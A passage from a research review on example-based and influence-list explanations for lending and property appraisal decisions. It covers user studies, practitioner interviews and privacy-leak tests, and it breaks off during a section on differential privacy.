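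Two errors among the past cases were a strong and reliable warning, because in this experiment the model's new prediction was always wrong when they appeared. Without that warning, participants overlooked most of the model's mistakes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing where the model had failed on similar people. To make those failures visible, the screen must show both the model's prediction and the true answer for each past case.

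The same warning would probably be much less useful on an influence list. These lists tend to fill with past cases that the model fits badly, as in Barshan and colleagues' digit test, so errors would appear whether the model's current prediction was right or wrong. A loan officer who treated those errors as a reason to overrule the model would do so too often. Relative influence removes this tendency and might keep the warning useful, but Chen and colleagues tested only nearest neighbours.

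Chen and colleagues' experiment also had no condition in which participants saw the prediction without an explanation, so some of the improvement over working alone may have come from the prediction itself. The smaller gains with feature weights suggest that the similar cases contributed too. Only 13 people did each task, most participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. Talking aloud may also have made participants think harder than an officer with a queue of applications would.

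Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven preferred feature weights, ten preferred similar cases, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights made better decisions with similar cases. Favourable ratings, like those AIDE's volunteers gave, are therefore weak evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

### Mixed results from other experiments

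Other experiments have found less benefit from examples. In one by Wang and Yin, which Chen and colleagues discuss, examples did not improve decisions more than feature weights did. Participants in that experiment saw only past cases that the model had predicted correctly, so they could not have noticed the model's mistakes, which were a useful warning to participants in Chen and colleagues' later study. The results may differ because the researchers chose different cases to show.

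Raees and Papangelis list example-based explanations among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance, citing three experiments. They report better results for methods that make people think before accepting advice, such as asking for a second opinion. Twenty of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, many of them crowd workers. An experienced appraiser shown a past sale might learn more from it than a crowd worker would, or might dismiss it more confidently.

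Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' results with 14 AI language models in place of people. On the income task, human participants had done best with similar cases, second best alone and worst with feature weights. Four of the language models reproduced that order, and most of the others swapped one neighbouring pair. But people had scored only half a percentage point higher alone than with feature weights, so the order of those two conditions was not well established. On the biographies, the language models did so well unaided that explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues recommend such tests as a complement to experiments with people. These results add only a little support for showing similar cases.

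The timing of contrary evidence may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the model's advice. Showing them only when a participant's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved decision accuracy by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it left participants with high trust worse off than showing none. These explanations were not lists of past cases, but a bank could test whether showing opposing cases only to officers who have accepted many recommendations in a row works better than showing them beside every application.

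### Whether past cases make a decision seem fair

A past case can also affect whether people consider a decision fair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote scenarios in which a computer made an unwelcome decision about someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. In one, an insurer denies a driver named Sarah its cheapest rate. The explanation describes Claire, a previous customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year. The researchers invented Claire, so her record didn't influence any model.

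The team compared this style of explanation with three others: the weight of each fact about the person, the changes that would have led to a better result, and statistics for people in the same demographic groups. The first is called "input influence", but it is unrelated to the influence of training cases. In one online experiment, 325 people each saw a single style, or no explanation, across 12 scenarios. The style made little difference to most ratings, except those of whether the loan process was fair and whether the computer had considered appropriate factors.

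In a second experiment, 65 people saw all four explanation styles applied to the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned the person down and explained why. Explanations that cited a similar case did worst most consistently. Participants rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate than when the explanation described changes that would have led to a better result. For loans, they also considered the refusal less deserved. An applicant who gets only one explanation may not react this way, because ratings dropped mainly when people could compare styles.

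Interviews with 19 other participants suggest why people object. Some accepted that an insurer should learn from past customers, but others thought it wrong to judge one person by what someone else had done. One participant said "he isn't the same person", and another pointed out that the earlier person might have done badly for unrelated reasons. Participants were more comfortable with decisions based on a person's own past behaviour. A list of strangers' defaults could provoke the same objections, although Binns and colleagues did not test such a list.

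*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared the same four styles using a real model. Each of 160 crowd workers saw one style and rated the fairness of six predictions of whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. The similar-case style usually gave the number of past defendants with identical recorded facts and the percentage whose outcome matched the prediction. Participants rated this style slightly less fair than the feature weights and the demographic statistics, but the differences fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

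One participant complained that the model had compared a defendant to "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom just over half had reoffended. The complaint was reasonable, since for 16% of the defendants in the test data, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the outcome the model predicted. A low fairness rating can therefore mean that the explanation has exposed weak evidence, which a decision maker may need to see.

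Dodge and colleagues also included predictions that would have changed if the defendant's recorded race had been different. Participants rated these as less fair than the other predictions. The gap was largest when the explanation stated that a different race would have changed the result. It was also somewhat larger with similar cases than with feature weights, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The similar cases showed that past outcomes were almost evenly split, a sign that the decision was borderline, but did not mention race as the reason.

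An influence list could make the evidence for a decision look thinner than it is, because five past loans may seem a poor basis for a decline even if the model learned from thousands. There is also little research to support a bank's hope that the list will reassure applicants. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of many kinds of explanation and found mixed effects on trust and no positive effects on how fair people considered a system.

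## Experiments on estimating prices and salaries from past cases

An appraiser who estimates a home's price from past sales must work out how much each difference between the homes changes the price. People often struggle with this kind of reasoning. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), participants saw examples from a model that followed a straight-line trend, but many reasoned from the closest example instead. When offered daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, for instance, some chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example.

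The 1996 study *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* describes how forecasters often recall a similar past situation and adjust its outcome slightly. This worked reasonably well when outcomes were highly predictable but poorly when they were less so, probably because past outcomes are partly luck, which forecasters carry over into their predictions. Forecasts improved significantly when people had both a database of past cases and a simple linear model.

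### How appraisers adjust a comparable

Appraisers adjust the sale price of each comparable to estimate what it would have sold for if it had matched the new home. Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025), guidance from a company that buys US mortgages from lenders, says the adjustments must reflect how the market responds to each difference. An appraiser shouldn't use a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot when market analysis supports $100. If the new home is 200 square feet larger than the comparable, the adjustment is $4,000 at the first rate and $20,000 at the second. The appraiser then chooses a value between the lowest and highest adjusted prices.

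Researchers at the National University of Singapore applied this practice to a model's estimates in *Comparables XAI*. Their tutorial uses a 106-year-old home and two comparables of the same age and construction quality:

| | New home | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (square feet) | 910 | 1,180 | 1,400 |
| Bathrooms | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Condition rating | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Miles from downtown | 2.34 | 2.39 | 2.45 |
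| Sale price | Unknown | $600,000 | $710,000 |
| Model's prediction | $504,600 | $554,400 | $630,000 |
| Weight for similarity | | 46% | 54% |

### From a weighted average to step-by-step adjustments

The simplest of the team's four explanation types averages the comparables' sale prices, giving more weight to more similar homes. Here the average is 0.46 × $600,000 + 0.54 × $710,000, or $659,400. That is probably too high because both comparables are larger than the new home.

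Another type fits a linear regression to the comparables and uses it to estimate the new home's price. But the screen shows at most four comparables, each with six facts, so many different lines can fit them perfectly. This can produce strange figures, as in the tutorial, where the regression adds only $18,600 for an extra 1,000 square feet.

One-step adjustments use the model to value the differences between homes. The software applies LIME around each comparable by generating slightly different homes, getting the model's predictions for them and fitting a straight line to the results. It then uses the slopes to adjust the comparable for all its differences from the new home at once. The adjustment can be wrong when the model's response isn't a straight line. For example, if an extra square foot adds more to the predicted price for a small home than for a large one, a slope measured at a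 large comparable will be too low for a small new home.

Step-by-step adjustments, which the team calls "trace adjustments", follow the model's predictions through a series of hypothetical homes between the comparable and the new one. The steps for comparable 1 are:

| Change to comparable 1 | Adjustment | Price after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $600,000 |
| Floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
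| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The prices differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. The same process lowers the price of comparable 2 from $710,000 to $662,300, and the weighted average of the two adjusted prices is $620,200.

The software finds the steps by fitting a chain of straight segments to the model's predictions. It tries to match the predictions while limiting four things that make the chain harder to read: changing several facts at once, changing the same fact twice, reversing direction and taking steps of very uneven size. Stronger limits made the chains match the model less closely. The limit on reversals barely changed how many occurred, so the team kept it weak. In the example, the price falls and then rises.

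The adjustments start from the comparable's actual sale price, not from the model's prediction for it. If the steps matched the model exactly, the result would therefore be:

adjusted price = model's prediction for the new home + (comparable's sale price − model's prediction for the comparable)

Each comparable thus corrects the model's estimate by the model's error on that comparable. This is useful if the model undervalues all three homes for the same reason, such as a popular nearby school missing from its data. The formula gives $504,600 + $45,600 = $550,200 for comparable 1 and $584,600 for comparable 2.

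The tutorial's adjusted prices are $20,500 and $77,700 higher than these, so its steps do not match the model closely. The team used the same figures to teach the one-step version, so the numbers illustrate the screen but provide little evidence about either method's accuracy.

The $44,800 adjustment for distance would also trouble an appraiser, because it is for a difference of about 260 feet. Fannie Mae ties adjustments to the market's response, but these reflect the model's. The model's only information about a home's location is its distance from downtown, and if it has learned the effect of distance badly, the adjustments will be wrong too.

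### Computer tests of the four types

The team first compared the four types without participants, using a model of house prices in King County, Washington. The model's predictions missed the sale price by $107,800 on average. With one to eight comparables, step-by-step adjustments gave the estimates closest to both the actual prices and the model's predictions. One-step adjustments came next, and the regression did about as poorly as the plain average. Using more comparables, or ones more similar to the house being priced, generally improved the estimates. The team found broadly the same pattern for salaries, energy use, crop yields and the response of cancer cells to drugs, although similarity mattered little for the drug estimates.

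Step-by-step adjustments also produced the narrowest range of adjusted prices. The same model makes every adjustment, so close agreement isn't independent confirmation, though it can look like it. If the model overvalues floor area and all the comparables are larger than the new home, every adjusted price will tend to be too low.

### The experiment with 330 people

The team then recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person estimated either house prices or salaries and used one of the four explanation types. Participants practiced on four cases with the answers revealed, then completed 20 cases without feedback, each with one to four comparables. Every screen also showed the model's prediction for the new case, its errors on the comparables and a combined estimate like the $620,200 above. The tutorial warned that the predictions and estimates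 could be wrong.

Participants answered with a range that they were 90% confident contained the actual price or salary. The team measured the width of the range and the error of its midpoint. It also calculated a combined score by treating the range as the middle 90% of a bell curve and taking the curve's height at the actual value. If a home sold for $560,000, a range of $500,000 to $600,000 would score almost three times as high as one of $400,000 to $700,000. If it sold for $650,000, the wider range would score about 40 times as high as the narrower one.

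| Measure | Step-by-step adjustments compared with the other three types | Two comparables instead of one | More than two comparables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the midpoint | Lower (p < 0.0001) | Lower (p < 0.0001) | No clear change from two to three (p = 0.013), then higher with four (p = 0.0014) |
| Width of the range | Narrower (p = 0.0008) | Narrower (p < 0.003) | No further improvement |
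| Combined score | Higher (p < 0.0001) | Higher (p < 0.0001) | No further improvement |

The team required p-values of 0.005 or less because it made several comparisons. The plain average, the regression and one-step adjustments did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. The team had expected one-step adjustments to beat the other two, as they did in the computer tests. A more accurate explanation therefore doesn't necessarily help people make more accurate estimates. The analysis measured errors on a standardised logarithmic scale, so the benefit of step-by-step adjustments is hard to express in dollars.

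Participants' ratings barely reflected this benefit. They mostly rated the comparables and adjustments as helpful and fairly easy to use, with no significant differences between explanation types. The detailed steps got slightly but not significantly lower ratings than the other parts of the screen. Each participant used only one explanation type, so the ratings don't show which type people would have preferred if they had compared them.

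The narrower ranges are harder to interpret than the lower errors. Participants earned a bonus of £0.10 for each range that contained the actual value and stayed within about 10% of it. Participants who were less certain therefore had a reason to give too narrow a range. The median bonus was £0.60, which suggests that a typical participant met both conditions in about six of the 20 cases. None of the three measures shows how often the 90% ranges contained the actual value, which would be the most direct check for overconfidence, but the higher combined scores suggest that the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

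Participants also gave narrower ranges when the comparables' values were closer together, although adjusted values can be close just because the same model made all the adjustments.

### How many past cases to show

In the computer tests, adding comparables improved accuracy up to eight, but participants' errors rose when they saw four instead of three. This may be because each extra sale gave participants another column of differences to check, whereas software can average any number of sales. The experiment did not test the cause.

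The gain from a second comparable may also have a simpler explanation. Participants were told in the tutorial that the tool shows fewer comparables when suitable ones are harder to find, so those who saw only one might have concluded that the home was unusual and given a wider range. That wouldn't explain why the midpoint of the range was also less accurate.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that private-equity investment decisions were better when based on a whole class of past cases than when based on a few cases familiar to the decision maker. In a separate test, combining past films according to their similarity produced better revenue forecasts than regression models did.

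These results are compatible if the software combines many cases but shows only a few. An appraiser's screen could show three adjusted sales in detail and give the average and spread for another twenty. Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* (2025) requires at least three completed sales in an appraisal report.

### What the experiment leaves open

Every participant in the 330-person experiment saw comparables, and every screen included the model's prediction. The results therefore cannot show whether comparables helped, because people might have done as well with the prediction alone.

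Participants could also have copied the combined estimate without studying the comparables. Step-by-step adjustments produced the most accurate combined estimates in the computer tests, so copying alone could have made the group that saw them the most accurate. The team could check for copying, as Chen and colleagues did, by comparing participants' errors with those of the combined estimate and the model's prediction on the same cases. If participants did no better than the combined estimate, an appraisal firm could use the estimate directly and save the appraiser's time.

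Other experiments on numerical estimates have included the missing comparison groups. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs. One group worked without a model and another saw only a model's predictions, which let the researchers separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a house-price experiment that compared two models and three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, and a version that also highlighted information likely to add to a person's own judgment. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses unaided, then revised the estimates after seeing the model's output.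 This lets researchers see whether each revision moved towards the sale price or only towards the model's prediction. Neither this experiment nor the one on ages showed past cases, but both designs would work with them.

Participants tried to predict the actual price or salary, so lower errors show better estimates but not a better understanding of the model. To test understanding, researchers would hide the model's output for a new home and ask participants to predict it.

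### Comparing influential sales with similar ones

The comparables in the 330-person experiment were similar cases rather than influential ones. The adjustment method needs only a home with a known price and a model that can value hypothetical homes. The comparable doesn't have to come from the training data, so even perfect adjustments wouldn't show which sales had influenced the model.

Adjusting the prices of influential sales could produce a very different screen. In the straight-line example from the start, the twin home sold for £250,000 and needs no adjustment. The two most influential sales were the 80-square-metre home at £230,000 and the 120-square-metre home at £270,000. At the model's £2,000 per square metre, their adjusted prices are £270,000 and £230,000. Both differ from the estimate by £20,000 because an adjusted price keeps the model's error on the original sale. Influential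 sales tend to have large errors, so their adjusted prices tend to be far from the estimate.

An appraiser who saw those two sales would probably give a wider range than one who saw the twin. The wider range could be sensible caution, or it could exaggerate the uncertainty because the appraiser saw two of the worst-fitting sales. Influential sales can also differ far more from the new home, like the distant places TracIn found for Palo Alto, and adjustments become less accurate as the differences grow.

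Researchers have compared ways of choosing cases, but not to answer this question. In *DIVINE* (2021), ten people compared sets of clothing images that different influence methods had selected from the training data. They judged which set was more diverse, how trustworthy the sets were, and which set helped explain a mistake by the model, but they did not estimate anything. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a study closer to what is needed, in which non-experts used the new image and a few examples to judge whether a prediction was correct. The study compared the nearest examples with ones more typical of the predicted class, so it didn't include influential cases.

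An experiment on house prices could randomly assign appraisers to one of four groups: no help, the model's prediction alone, the prediction with similar sales, or the prediction with influential sales. The last two groups would need to see the same number of sales in the same layout, and the researchers would have to state how they defined influence. They could test adjustments separately by showing them to half the appraisers in each of those two groups. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the adjustments rather than the choice of sales.

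The test homes should include some that the model values well and some that it values badly because of a faulty training record, such as a sale entered at ten times its real price. Showing influential sales is most likely to help with the badly valued homes, because the faulty record may appear on the list. The key measure would be whether appraisers move away from the model's bad estimates without also rejecting its good ones. Average error alone could hide a benefit that appears in only a few homes.

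## Interviews and surveys with people who would use the lists

An influence list can help a loan officer or appraiser only if they want to read it and have the time. Researchers have asked people who build or use machine-learning models about such explanations, but few of those people approve loans or appraise homes.

### Ten interviews in high-risk fields

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about explanations based on training cases. Six built models and four used them. All had at least a month's experience with machine learning, and most worked in fields that EU law treats as high-risk, such as healthcare and employment. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2023 tests in which random starts masked the effect of single training images.

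None of the ten were familiar with explanations based on training cases. Three developers used other kinds of explanation, two of them through ready-made SHAP software.

A doctor who used a model to support diagnoses wanted to see training cases similar to the patient's, to judge how far to trust the model. The doctor found heat maps of medical images unsatisfying. For example, a highlighted area at the base of the lung didn't explain why the model had diagnosed a partly collapsed lung instead of fluid around it. Similar past scans with each diagnosis might explain the choice better. But the doctor called looking into the training data a "luxury" that takes time, and described going back and forth with the software as "absolutely unrealistic".

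A developer of health models doubted that a single training case would be informative in a large data set and preferred to see relevant data at "collection level". Computer tests support this doubt, because removing one case often has no detectable effect even when removing a group does.

### Why the researchers turned to developers

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten interviews in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* and concluded that developers were the main audience. The developers mostly used standard models, spent much of their time on data, and often traced faults to bad records. They could remove or correct those records, or collect more data. Users tended to ignore a model when its suggestions didn't help, and two of them had little interest in the training data because they couldn't change it.

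In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues described the users as open to seeing training cases and called for research on how such explanations could help people work with models. The later focus on developers makes sense for a debugging tool, but the interviews provide little evidence about decision makers. Nobody interviewed worked in lending or property. Three of the four users worked with chatbots, mainly for help with writing, ideas or routine questions. Only the doctor had a job much like a loan officer's, and the doctor was interested but short of time.

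The researchers recruited all ten participants through their own network, which they acknowledge may have biased the sample. Machine-learning researchers probably know more developers than loan officers. The interview guide also included a question, marked as relevant to developers, about which training data matter when a model behaves unexpectedly.

A loan officer can also act on a list without changing the training data. If three of the five defaults on the list come from a lending scheme that the bank has since closed, the officer can give the model's recommendation less weight.

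### What 31 developers chose

The 2024 survey included only people who had developed models, so it couldn't test whether decision makers would benefit less than developers. The 31 participants, recruited through contacts and social media, imagined debugging a bird-identification app and a loan-approval app. The loan app used a logistic regression model trained on a German credit data set with six facts about each applicant, and it was right 68% of the time.

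Each participant saw one applicant whom the model had misjudged. They then chose the settings that gave them the most useful information about the error.

| Setting | Choices in the loan task |
|---|---|
| Change made to the training cases | Remove them: 13; change their outcomes: 5; give them ten times the weight: 13 |
| Measure of the effect | Loss: 11; probability of the true outcome: 7; probability of the predicted outcome: 13 |
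| Number of training cases shown, from 1 to 10 | Ten: 19; five: 6; three: 3; four, six or seven: 1 each |

Each way of changing the training cases gives a different definition of influence, and the developers didn't agree on one. Their choices often depended on what they thought had caused the error. A developer who suspected wrong records might remove or correct them, while one who thought the training data had too few similar applicants might give those applicants more weight. A bank that builds one tool for everyone may therefore need to offer several definitions and label them clearly.

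Participants who preferred probabilities found them easier to understand than the loss. Those who preferred the loss valued it mainly for the bird task, because it accounts for every possible species. Nguyen and colleagues report no significant preference for any measure. However, 18 of 30 people chose the loss on the bird task, and a chi-squared test on that task alone gives a p-value of about 0.003, so that preference may be real.

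Developers preferred longer lists. Across the two tasks, 64% of the choices were for ten cases, and nobody chose one or two. Participants wanted an overview of the error that was still short enough to "keep the analysis manageable". Ten was the maximum, so some might have preferred 20 or 100.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a need to attribute errors to groups of training cases. But their software ranked the cases one at a time and left out any without a statistically detectable effect. It then retrained the model to show the effect of changing the selected cases together. The developers were therefore choosing a longer list of individually ranked cases, shown with their combined effect. Such a list can still miss two cases that have an effect only when changed together.

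Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, which may not have been the one that best explained the error. They also knew that the model had made a mistake, whereas a loan officer may need different information to find out whether it has.

### Students thinking aloud

Before its 330-person experiment, *Comparables XAI* studied 25 university students as they estimated house prices, salaries and energy use from past cases and explained their thinking. Some used only the closest one or two cases, even when the screen showed more. One said two were enough because the third differed from the home being priced in too many ways.

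Some students also looked at the model's errors on the past cases. One gave a higher estimate than the model's after noticing that the model had undervalued all the comparables. Another couldn't draw any conclusion when the model had overvalued some comparables and undervalued others. An influence list could often cause this problem. In the straight-line example, one of the two most influential sales was £20,000 above the line and the other was £20,000 below it.

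Students liked seeing the step-by-step adjustments, but several found them overwhelming, and students usually kept the details hidden. After a few practice cases, one student was convinced by the adjusted prices and felt "lazy" about opening the full table, especially with three or four comparables. These students were paid for an hour-long session and had no other homes waiting to be valued. A busy appraiser would probably stop checking at least as soon, and could then miss a home whose adjustments were badly wrong.

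### Five property professionals

The team also interviewed four property valuers and a business analyst who worked with valuers. All five were willing to try AI tools, though one said they wouldn't trust a prediction without an explanation. The interviewees preferred explanations that used comparables with adjustments. One said this matched professional practice and would let valuers check the model's reasoning quickly.

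Another participant often struggled to find enough relevant sales and wanted AI to help. *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026) describes a model that learns which past sales to use as comparables. It predicts about as well as traditional selection methods with fewer comparables, which should make them easier for people to check. But an appraiser may not accept the sales that help the model most.

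The professionals disagreed about the hypothetical homes in the step-by-step adjustments. One warned that basing the next adjustment on these homes could add uncertainty because they have no real market price. Another welcomed them as extra reference points when real comparables were scarce. Using them to check the model would be a mistake, though, because their prices come from the same model. The professionals stressed that the screen should clearly present these homes as hypothetical.

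An influence list avoids this problem if it shows only real sales. But one professional took a large adjustment as a sign that the comparables weren't similar enough, and many influential sales would need large adjustments. So an appraiser might reject the list even if it correctly showed how the model reached its estimate.

The team showed the professionals only explanations that used comparables, so the interviews can't reveal whether the professionals would have preferred another kind, such as feature weights. They may also have been reluctant to criticise a design in front of the people who made it.

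### Staff who handle credit and insurance claims

Recent interviews with people who decide on loans or insurance claims rarely cover explanations based on past cases. *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It reports interviews with staff who use AI for business loans or to check car-insurance claims for fraud. One need the team identified was seeing similar past cases and their outcomes to help check the current decision. The team turned this into a requirement to show three to six cases, including some with the opposite outcome. IBM's loan tutorial, by contrast, uses only past applicants with the same rating as the new applicant.

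Six staff members, three from each field, then ranked several designs for each kind of explanation. They generally preferred concise designs, such as a few decision rules or a chart comparing the case's risk with that of similar cases. Compliance officers, consultants and developers often wanted more complete and technical detail. So a bank that asked only its compliance department could end up with a screen its loan officers wouldn't read. But with so few participants, the rankings are only a rough guide to what loan officers want.

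An influence list would meet only some of the wider requirements in the study. Seven academic and industry experts scored each requirement from zero to two. They gave the highest score, 1.8, to helping people understand how to change a decision, which a list of other people's loans can't do. They gave 1.7 to encouraging users to look up or verify information, which a list could do if the officer can open the original records. They gave 1.5 to helping staff explain a decision to the person affected, but a list is of limited use for that because the bank has reason not to share other customers' records.

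### Time to produce and read a list

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, in 2025 for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). The published questions were about explanations in general, not past cases. Like Nguyen's team, the researchers recruited partly through their own network.

Participants expected software to respond quickly once staff were using it. One developer was willing to leave an analysis running overnight, but another participant said nobody would use a model that took an hour. A bank could therefore run slow deletion tests overnight for its developers, but an officer's list has to be ready with the recommendation.

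Staff also need time to read the list. Another participant said financial-crime investigators had to clear cases within one to three days. A loan officer with similar deadlines might read a one-line summary of how much the listed loans matter, and open the list only for borderline applications.

Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people follow a model more often. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises earlier experiments with people who weren't experts in the tasks, including one in which participants were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. A rushed officer might therefore stick with a first impression and ignore both the recommendation and the list.

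### What stated wishes can show

What people say they want can help a bank decide how long a list should be and predict whether staff will open it and what would make them dismiss it. It is much less useful for predicting whether the list will improve decisions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, most of the people who preferred feature weights made better decisions with similar cases. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports a test with 22 clinicians in which the format of an explanation was linked to speed, mental effort and trust. The format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but the test was small enough to miss a modest effect.

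People can also undervalue explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these improved their accuracy. A bank that relied on a survey of its officers could therefore reject a useful list, particularly if the list might reveal something uncomfortable.

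*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarises earlier research suggesting that explanations help mainly when they let people check whether the output is correct. The lists may therefore help appraisers more than loan officers. An appraiser can often look up a listed sale, visit the street or ask a colleague why the price was unusual. Loan officers might be just as keen to see past cases, but they would need access to the loan files to check them.

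## Tests of privacy leaks and tampering

An influence list for a loan decision shows the loan officer other customers' incomes, debts and loan outcomes. Even with the names removed, someone who knows that a neighbour earns £31,500 and borrowed £12,000 in 2021 may recognise the row and learn that the neighbour defaulted. Researchers have tested how much of the training data such lists reveal, and whether the people who train a model or supply its data can change which cases rank highest.

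### How much of the training data the lists revealed

The most direct test of disclosure is by Shokri, Strobel and Zick, in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*. In the first version, dated June 2019, they used Koh and Liang's influence function to list the one, five or ten most influential training cases for each prediction. They tested this on two data sets, one of 2,400 photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 used for training, and one drawn from the hospital records of diabetic patients that Koh and Liang had used.

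A training case often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same case, so a list produced for a past patient may include the patient's own record. With lists of five, this happened for 64% of the patients. It happened for 36% of the photographs with a neural network. With a support vector machine, another type of classifier, about 90% of the training photographs ranked first on their own lists.

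Confirming that someone is in the training data can be harmful in itself. Everyone in the hospital data has diabetes, and everyone in a lender's repayment records has borrowed from that lender.

Shokri and colleagues also measured how many training cases an outsider could collect from many lists. With random inputs, 1,000 ten-case lists together revealed less than 2% of the photographs and about 3% of the patients. Realistic inputs revealed far more, but the total levelled off because the same cases kept coming up. Barshan and colleagues saw similar repetition in their digit test.

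This repetition makes the risk very uneven. The neural network's top-five lists for the 1,800 training photographs included one photograph 407 times, while 1,154 never appeared on another photograph's list. One patient appeared on 258 lists. At a bank, a few past borrowers could become familiar to the whole lending department, while most might never appear on an officer's screen.

### Who appears most often

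Shokri and colleagues report that minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than others. Their figures for the hospital data show how often patients appeared on their own lists:

| Group | Share of the data | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 34% | 64% | 77% |
| Under 10 years old | Less than 0.1% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| White | 74% | 34% | 64% | 77% |
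| African American | 19% | 38% | 68% | 81% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 39% | 64% | 76% |
| Asian American | Less than 1% | 25% | 64% | 89% |

The difference is large for young children but small and inconsistent for ethnic groups. Asian American patients, for example, were less likely than average to rank first but more likely to be in the top ten. The children's figures are based on very few patients, but the photographs show a similar pattern. Of the 15 bird pictures, 85% appeared in their own top five, compared with 36% of all pictures. Having unusual values for the facts the model uses seems to matter more than belonging to a minority.

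Influence rankings favour unusual cases, so better software could not remove this exposure. Four children's records revealed the fault in Koh and Liang's readmission model, and in a real hospital the list would have disclosed those records.

There is still little evidence about influence lists in particular. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They list only one as using the influence of training cases, and its attack requires inside access to the model and its training. They classify Shokri and colleagues' study by its separate tests of feature attributions. Across the studies that try to identify training cases, they repeatedly find that outliers and hard-to-fit records leak more, so a few people can be at high risk even when the average risk is low.

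Other explanations can also leak training data, though less directly than an influence list, which shows the records themselves. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, researchers used counterfactual explanations for the home-equity credit file to infer who was in the training data. They identified about 5% of the training applicants while wrongly flagging 1% of other people. In several tests on other data, they did little better than guessing.

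A bank can't assume that a vaguer explanation is safer, either. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that better feature attributions can leak more, which suggests a conflict between privacy and usefulness. Oksuz and colleagues reject this as a general rule and argue that the risk depends on whether the explanation keeps the specific information an attacker needs.

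### Restricting, summarising or replacing the records

Restricting the list to staff doesn't make it less faithful, because the officer still sees the real cases. But the officer is still a stranger seeing those borrowers' data, and may save the list or attach it to a loan file. Oksuz and colleagues argue that a stored explanation is itself sensitive data. They recommend access permissions, encryption, limits on how long the bank keeps it, and logs of who opened it. These are standard security measures, and the review classes access control and retention limits as proposals rather than tested defences. Limiting how many lists each person can request would slow bulk collection, but would do little to protect a borrower who appears on hundreds of lists.

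A bank could instead show a summary, such as "four of the five most influential loans defaulted, and three came from the same lending scheme". This can be accurate, and it may be all a busy officer would read. The weighted error that Rosaler and colleagues calculated for bond prices also summarises many past trades without showing any of them. But an officer can't use a summary to spot a wrongly recorded loan. Summaries of small groups can also reveal private information. If all five loans defaulted, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among the five knows that the neighbour defaulted. A bank could require every figure to cover at least 20 loans, but that would obscure or remove the isolated cases that often have the most influence.

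Synthetic stand-ins are invented records that resemble the real ones. They look like ordinary cases to the reader, but they never influenced the model, and no one can check them against a file. Making a record more typical removes much of what made it influential. In the straight-line example from the start, the 80-square-metre home raised the estimate by £5,700 because it sold for £230,000. Had it sold for £210,000, the price on the line, the increase would have been only £1,700. Showing the typical price with the original effect would make the model look irrational, while keeping the unusual price might still identify the home.

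A bank could also show only borrowers who have agreed to it. Each displayed case would be real, but the list would no longer contain the most influential ones. If one borrower in ten agreed, and agreement had nothing to do with influence, the bank would on average have to go down to about rank 50 to find five cases it could show. Defaulters might also refuse more often than repayers, which would make the evidence for a decline look weaker than it was. The bank could leave the gaps visible instead, for example by stating that it can't show four of the top five cases. Training the model only on people who agreed would make the list faithful again, but the bank would lose most of its training data.

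### Why differential privacy works against the list

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a procedure releases. The procedure, M, includes some deliberate randomness. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results O, it must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

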